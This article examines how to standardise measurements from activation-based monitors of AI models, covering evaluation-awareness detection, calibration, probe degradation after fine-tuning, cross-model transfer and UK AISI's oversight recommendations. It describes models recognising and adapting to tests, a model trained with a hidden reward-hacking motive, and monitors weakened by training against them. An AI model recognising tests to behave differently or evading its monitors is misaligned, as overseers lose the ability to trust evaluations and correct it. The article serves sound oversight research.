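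Of the assessors, Goodfire has announced the work that most clearly consists of reading internal states. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse what happens inside models during training. Mother Jones calls the terms the vaguest of the four, since neither company has defined the "deep access" Goodfire will have. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

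Goodfire's work with OpenAI could still produce useful evidence, because Goodfire may find faults during training that OpenAI's text-based monitors miss. But the work mainly serves OpenAI, and outsiders reading the published findings would need to know which training runs Goodfire examined, what its tools failed to detect and what OpenAI asked it to leave out.

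## What a measurement standard would have to specify

Suppose two AI companies each report that their newest model recognised 20% of its safety tests as tests. Readers can compare the figures only if both companies measured the same thing in the same way. One company might have run a probe on the last token of each prompt, while the other might have counted every transcript in which at least one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned testing. Existing laws and standards on explainability do not cover such choices.

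### Terms from the science of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has names for what the two companies would need to agree on. The *measurand* is the exact quantity someone intends to measure. A *reference material* is a sample with a known value. *Calibration* means comparing an instrument's readings with known values and working out how to correct the readings. *Uncertainty* is the range of values that a reading reasonably supports.

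| Term | For a thermometer | For a monitor of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The temperature of the water in this pan | Whether the model represented its situation as a test while it wrote this response |
| Reference material | Melting ice, at 0 °C | Transcripts for which researchers know the answer |
| Calibration | It shows 0.4 °C in melting ice, so the user subtracts 0.4 | It catches a known share of real cases and falsely flags a known share of others, so the user corrects the rate |
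| Uncertainty | Plus or minus 0.2 °C | The range of true rates that fit the flags |

Any thermometer can be checked against melting ice, whose temperature does not depend on the instrument. Researchers have no reference that dependable for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The closest is a model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark the tests it recognises, but it marks mostly exam-style questions.

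Without reference cases, nobody can turn a share of flagged transcripts into a true rate. Let $o$ be the share that the monitor flags, $a$ its false-alarm rate and $c$ the share of real cases it catches. The true rate $r$ is then

$$r = \frac{o-a}{c-a}$$

If a monitor flags 20% of transcripts and has a false-alarm rate of 4%, the model recognised about 19% of its tests if the monitor catches 90% of real cases, but about 62% if it catches 30%. The monitor that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude Opus 4.6 has a false-alarm rate of roughly 4% but no known catch rate, so they recommend it only for comparisons. Even a comparison requires the catch rate to stay about the same across evaluations, and it probably didn't on their blackmail test.

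### Defining the state

A standard has to define the state precisely enough that two graders would classify the same evidence the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this the hardest part of designing the grader for their descriptions. The grader had to separate descriptions that refer directly to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as test awareness, because GPQA is a benchmark for AI models. It did not count a description that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam.

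A stricter or looser rule could also be reasonable. A stricter one would reject the GPQA description, because a model can recognise a style of question without recognising that somebody is testing it now. A looser one would accept the chemistry exam. Each rule would give a different rate for the same model. The two real conversations that the monitor flagged were both about designing evaluations, which suggests that it also detects testing as a topic.

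### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The choice of layer can decide what an auditor finds. For their auditing contest, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders at two depths of a model with a hidden motive to exploit biases in reward models. The descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias. Those from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's particular habits but never the motive behind them. An auditor with only the later descriptions would have found the habits and might have reported no sign of a motive.

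A layer number also means little outside one model, since layer 31 is in the middle of some networks and doesn't exist in others. A standard could specify that depth be reported as a fraction of the network's total layers. That makes reports easier to read, but the most informative depth can still vary from model to model.

The choice of tokens matters for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled tokens from the model's responses but not from its tool calls. If an agent represented its situation as a test only while making a tool call, their procedure would miss that representation.

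### Combining the readings

Monitors produce readings for single tokens, but companies report on whole transcripts. The reported results can depend heavily on the rule that connects the two, such as the admittedly arbitrary any-of-50 rule that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used.

Model A recognises 30% of its tests, and the state is readable at 20% of tokens in those transcripts. Model B recognises 60% of its tests, but the state is readable at only 2% of tokens. This example assumes that the monitor never raises a false alarm and that tokens are independent.

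| Rule for flagging a transcript | Model A flagged | Model B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 10 tokens | 26.8% | 11.0% |
| Any of 50 tokens | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| Any of 200 tokens | 30.0% | 58.9% |
| At least 5 of 50 tokens | 29.4% | 0.2% |

Model B is twice as likely as model A to recognise a test, yet two of the four rules make it look much less aware. The rule that flags a transcript on any of 200 tokens comes closest to the truth for both models, but it is also the most prone to false alarms. If each token has a 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag 87% of transcripts in which the model did not recognise a test. A rule requiring at least 5 of 50 tokens would flag about 0.015% of them.

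The right rule depends on the purpose. A company looking for a single dangerous moment would want a rule that one token can trigger, while a company estimating how common a state is would prefer one that is less prone to false alarms. A standard could fix one rule for published comparisons. It could also require companies to publish the reading for every sampled token, so that anyone could apply a different rule.

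### Reference data, thresholds and uncertainty

The reference data should resemble the traffic the company will monitor, and the report should state who labelled the data, because the error rates partly measure agreement with the labeller. Published reference transcripts are likely to end up in the training data of later models, which may then treat them differently from new material. A standards body would therefore probably have to keep some of its transcripts private and replace them regularly.

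A report should state the false-alarm rate and the catch rate at the threshold in use. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a detector performs poorly at the strict thresholds that companies need. The report should also estimate how common the state is, because when a state is rare, most flags can be false even if both rates are good.

If a monitor flags 10 of 50 transcripts, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. The figure could also change if the company drew another 50 tokens from the same transcripts or generated a second description of the same activation, because an autoencoder produces a different description each time. A company can measure this variation by repeating the whole procedure on the same transcripts. The unknown catch rate is harder to include, and in the example above it moved the answer from 19% to 62%. An honest report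 would give that range next to the sampling error, or say it is unknown.

### Retesting after the model changes

Regulators of ordinary measuring instruments already have to deal with software that changes after approval. *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* (Esche, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for devices such as taximeters. EU law requires these instruments to identify their software and keep evidence of any intervention. International guidance from 2023 extends this to neural networks through a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does.

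A fingerprint shows that someone changed the network but not whether the change matters. A small repair and a new function both produce a new fingerprint, and an inspector needs the stored weights to find out more. Esche and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the first one's outputs and issuing a warning when its predictions become less accurate. In their experiments, a 3% drop in accuracy triggered the warning. This method works without access to the weights, but it does not flag small changes in behaviour or test a monitor that depends on activations.

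Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training probes on two small open models, then altering the models in twelve ways that companies commonly use while leaving the probes unchanged. Some of these were forms of quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others were forms of LoRA, which trains a model further with less computation by adding small matrices to its weights. QLoRA does the same to a quantised model.

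| Change to the model | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of cases | None of 840 |
| LoRA, matrices kept separate | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, matrices merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Both quantisation and further training would change a fingerprint, but only further training often damaged the probes. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that predict whether the model should refuse.

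AUROC understated some of the losses. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the typical fall in AUROC across all the changes was only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate typically fell by almost 12 percentage points. A company that retested its monitor and reported only AUROC could wrongly conclude that the monitor still worked about as well as before.

Further training mostly moved the information without destroying it. Suppose a probe scores an activation by subtracting its second number from its first, and flags any score above zero. High-stakes texts give (2, 0) and low-stakes texts give (0, 2), so they score 2 and −2. If training rotates the activations, the same texts might give (1.2, 1.6) and (−1.6, 1.2), which score −0.4 and −2.8. The probe no longer flags the high-stakes texts, although the two activations are as far apart as before.

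Duan's least demanding repair undoes such a shift without new labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. The unchanged probe then scores $Ah$ instead of $h$. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient criterion that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. The probes for personal information, however, returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

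The evidence comes from two models with 2 and 7 billion weights, and mostly from probes that used the last token of the prompt. In a small additional check, probes on the model's responses lost more. Duan recommends retesting by default after any further training and doing a quick check after quantisation, which seems a reasonable starting rule for a standard. The rule would matter in the hiring example, because a vendor that trains a rented model on its clients' past decisions could easily make a probe the developer had validated unreliable, and the probe would still produce scores.

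### Comparing one model with another

A probe normally works only on the model that it was trained on. Models differ in how many numbers an activation contains, and even when the sizes match, the same position can mean different things. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the problem by describing an activation through its relation to a shared set of examples, which they call anchors. They join the activations from all the layers into one long vector $g(x)$ for the text $x$, do the same for each anchor $a_i$, and compute the angle between the two:

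$$R_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Suppose one model gives a text the vector (1, 0) and two anchors the vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. A second model might give the same three texts the vectors (0, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 0), which produce the same angles. A probe trained on the first model's angles can therefore score texts in the second. Including every layer also removes the need to decide which layers correspond.

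The table gives AUROCs for probes on several tasks. On the question sets, the probe predicts which answer is correct. On the maths problems, it predicts from the first 128 tokens whether the model's solution will be right. On the last two sets, it predicts whether another model, Llama Guard, would label the reply unsafe. For the last column, the researchers chose the best source probe by testing the candidates on other models, without using any labels from the target.

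| Task | Ordinary probe on the same model | Anchored probe on the same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Maths problems | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

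Describing activations by angles reduced performance little on the same model and sometimes improved it. When a probe trained on maths problems was tested on a second set of maths questions, the anchored version scored 0.753 and the ordinary one 0.630. Performance fell more when probes moved to another model. The transferred probe kept 81% of the anchored probe's advantage over guessing on BeaverTails, and 85% across the two safety sets. The losses were larger at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, which is closer to how companies use monitors. In a separate test on Qwen models, Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes withstood further training better than ordinary ones.

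Some transfers failed completely. The transferred maths probe scored 0.524 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, about the same as guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. On TruthfulQA, every transferred probe was close to guessing on one small Llama model, although a probe trained on that model did well. Without labelled examples from the new model, a company would see plausible scores and have no sign that the probe had stopped working. This is a serious gap because the method is most useful when labels are missing. Bakker and Louizos list predicting such failures as future work.

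A standard could use the anchors as a shared scale, published by one body and run through every model. Metrologists would not consider them reference material, because nobody knows which internal states each model has while processing them.

A probe developed on a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-weight model in the same family, while a probe trained directly on the larger model scored 0.960. This suggests that assessors with little computing power could develop a probe on a small model and then check it on a larger one from the same family.

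### Getting the activations out

An assessor can apply a standard only if the company's systems can record activations while they serve users. These recordings are large. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, recording every layer for a 1,000-token résumé takes about 262 megabytes, while the text itself takes a few kilobytes.

Recording activations also slows the model down if the software has to wait for each copy to finish. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies activations into a separate area of the GPU's memory and moves them to the main computer in the background. On batches of stored requests, the system added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time. The standard hooks in PyTorch, the software most researchers use, added 34%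 to 60% when recording the same points. With live requests at moderate load, the new system added about 6%.

The connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer limits how much can be recorded. When Yu and colleagues recorded all 325 available points while the model processed prompts, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, compared with 13% to 32% for a smaller set of points. An operator who reaches the limit can either slow the model down or let the system skip some requests, such as the most recent ones. If the skipped requests differ from the rest, any rate calculated without them will be biased, so a report should state how many were skipped and by what rule.

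Recording activations can also change them. Most recording points left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, but some prevented the software from merging steps, which caused small rounding differences. A developer could avoid the storage problem by keeping the exact weights and prompts and computing the activations later, and a standard could accept either stored or recomputed activations.

### What the UK AI Security Institute recommends

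For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. They conclude that today's oversight methods depend on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text, and identify more than twenty ways this could happen. They consider methods that read activations a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

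Taylor summarises four recommendations from the institute's researchers, which not every expert they interviewed necessarily shares. Developers should use a varied set of existing techniques, including probes. They should track and report changes in the properties that their oversight depends on, and forecast whether those properties will last, so that a safety argument does not "silently expire". They should preserve oversight by design, which includes keeping logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. They should also fund research on newer methods as fallbacks.

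The second recommendation comes closest to a measurement standard. One of the properties the institute wants developers to track is representational drift, a change in how a model stores concepts as training continues, which spoiled Duan's probes. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of these properties. The recommendation does not specify how to measure any of them, so two developers could follow it and still produce figures that are not comparable.

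To preserve oversight, the institute also wants developers to keep their most informative and fragile monitoring signals out of training, and to choose held-out signals that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they train against. If developers train against a monitor, it can lose its value as evidence, because the training may lower its readings without removing the behaviour behind them.

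### A report on one monitor

The form below is an illustration that no standards body has adopted. Its entries describe the monitor that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6. The rows on the weights, the results, training and retesting show what a developer would have to add.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | The model represents its situation as a test or benchmark while it responds |
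| Evidence that counts | A description that refers directly to a test or benchmark; the format or subject of the task is not enough |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, with a fingerprint of the exact weights |
| Instrument | A natural language autoencoder, with a second model to grade its descriptions |
| Layer | About two-thirds of the way through the network |
| Tokens | 50 at random from the model's responses, without tool calls |
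| Combining rule | Flag the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions counts |
| Check on the grader | Agreed with researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions |
| False alarms | 2 of 50 transcripts of internal coding work; 95% interval from below 1% to about 14% |
| Catch rate | Unknown |
| Results | For each evaluation, the number of transcripts, the share flagged and its interval |
| Checks on the reading | Rose and fell with steering on six evaluations; fell or stayed level on eleven when prompts became more realistic |
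| Known failure | On the blackmail test, lower than the awareness the model put in writing |
| Use in training | Whether any training rewarded low readings from this monitor or a similar one |
| Next test | After any further training; a quick check after quantisation |
| Suitable use | Comparing evaluations with the same procedure, not estimating a true rate |

"Unknown" is the most important entry. It prevents readers from treating a low reading as evidence that the model seldom recognises tests, and researchers can see from it what to work on next. Even if a company filled in every other row in good faith, its monitor could still miss most cases.

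### Standardising now or waiting

The case for starting on a standard soon is that older methods of checking models are getting weaker while companies are giving their systems more to do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluations based only on a model's outputs are increasingly undermined by models that recognise tests and adapt to them. Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (July 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. It also points out that cybersecurity specialists had decades to develop shared rules about what to log and which threats to watch for. The article covers the monitoring of agents in general, and most of the logs it discusses are text.

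The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in January 2026 that companies develop standards for measuring how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. It did not extend the recommendation to activations.

The main reason to wait is that methods are changing quickly. A standard written in 2024 would probably have been built around sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on them the following year. Natural language autoencoders appeared only in May 2026, and tests have already shown that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that their descriptions are true. A standard that prescribed a tool could commit companies to a weak tool and discourage work on better ones.

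Differences in architecture are another obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends a token through the same layers repeatedly, so a report has to give both the layer number and the pass number to identify an activation. GPT-OSS, the model on which the maths probe failed, uses a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos suspect this contributed to the failure but could not separate its effect from that of other differences.

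Most of the form above reveals little about a model's design, which weakens the objection that a standard would expose trade secrets. Companies do guard their designs, and Anthropic restricts what its staff may tell METR's assessors about model architecture. But a depth given as a fraction does not disclose the number of layers, and angles to shared anchors do not disclose the size of the activations. The company would still have computed the angles itself, so an outsider would need some way to check that it had used the right model and had not left out unfavorable transcripts. An embedded assessor could do that without publishing anything about the architecture.

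The objections about maturity apply mainly to a standard that sets a pass mark or prescribes a tool. A pass mark for evaluation awareness would need a catch rate, which nobody has. A standard that asks companies to disclose their choices would work even if the tool were poor or were replaced next year. A completed form could make a poor monitor look official, especially to readers who skip the row marked "Unknown". Publishing the readings for individual tokens would reduce that risk, because a critic could recalculate the result under a stricter rule.

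Waiting would also lose information about the models in use today. If companies start reporting in 2028, researchers who want to know whether internal states have become harder to read since 2026 will need the old weights and prompts, and a monitor that works on both generations of models. A company that has deleted the old weights could not provide this comparison.
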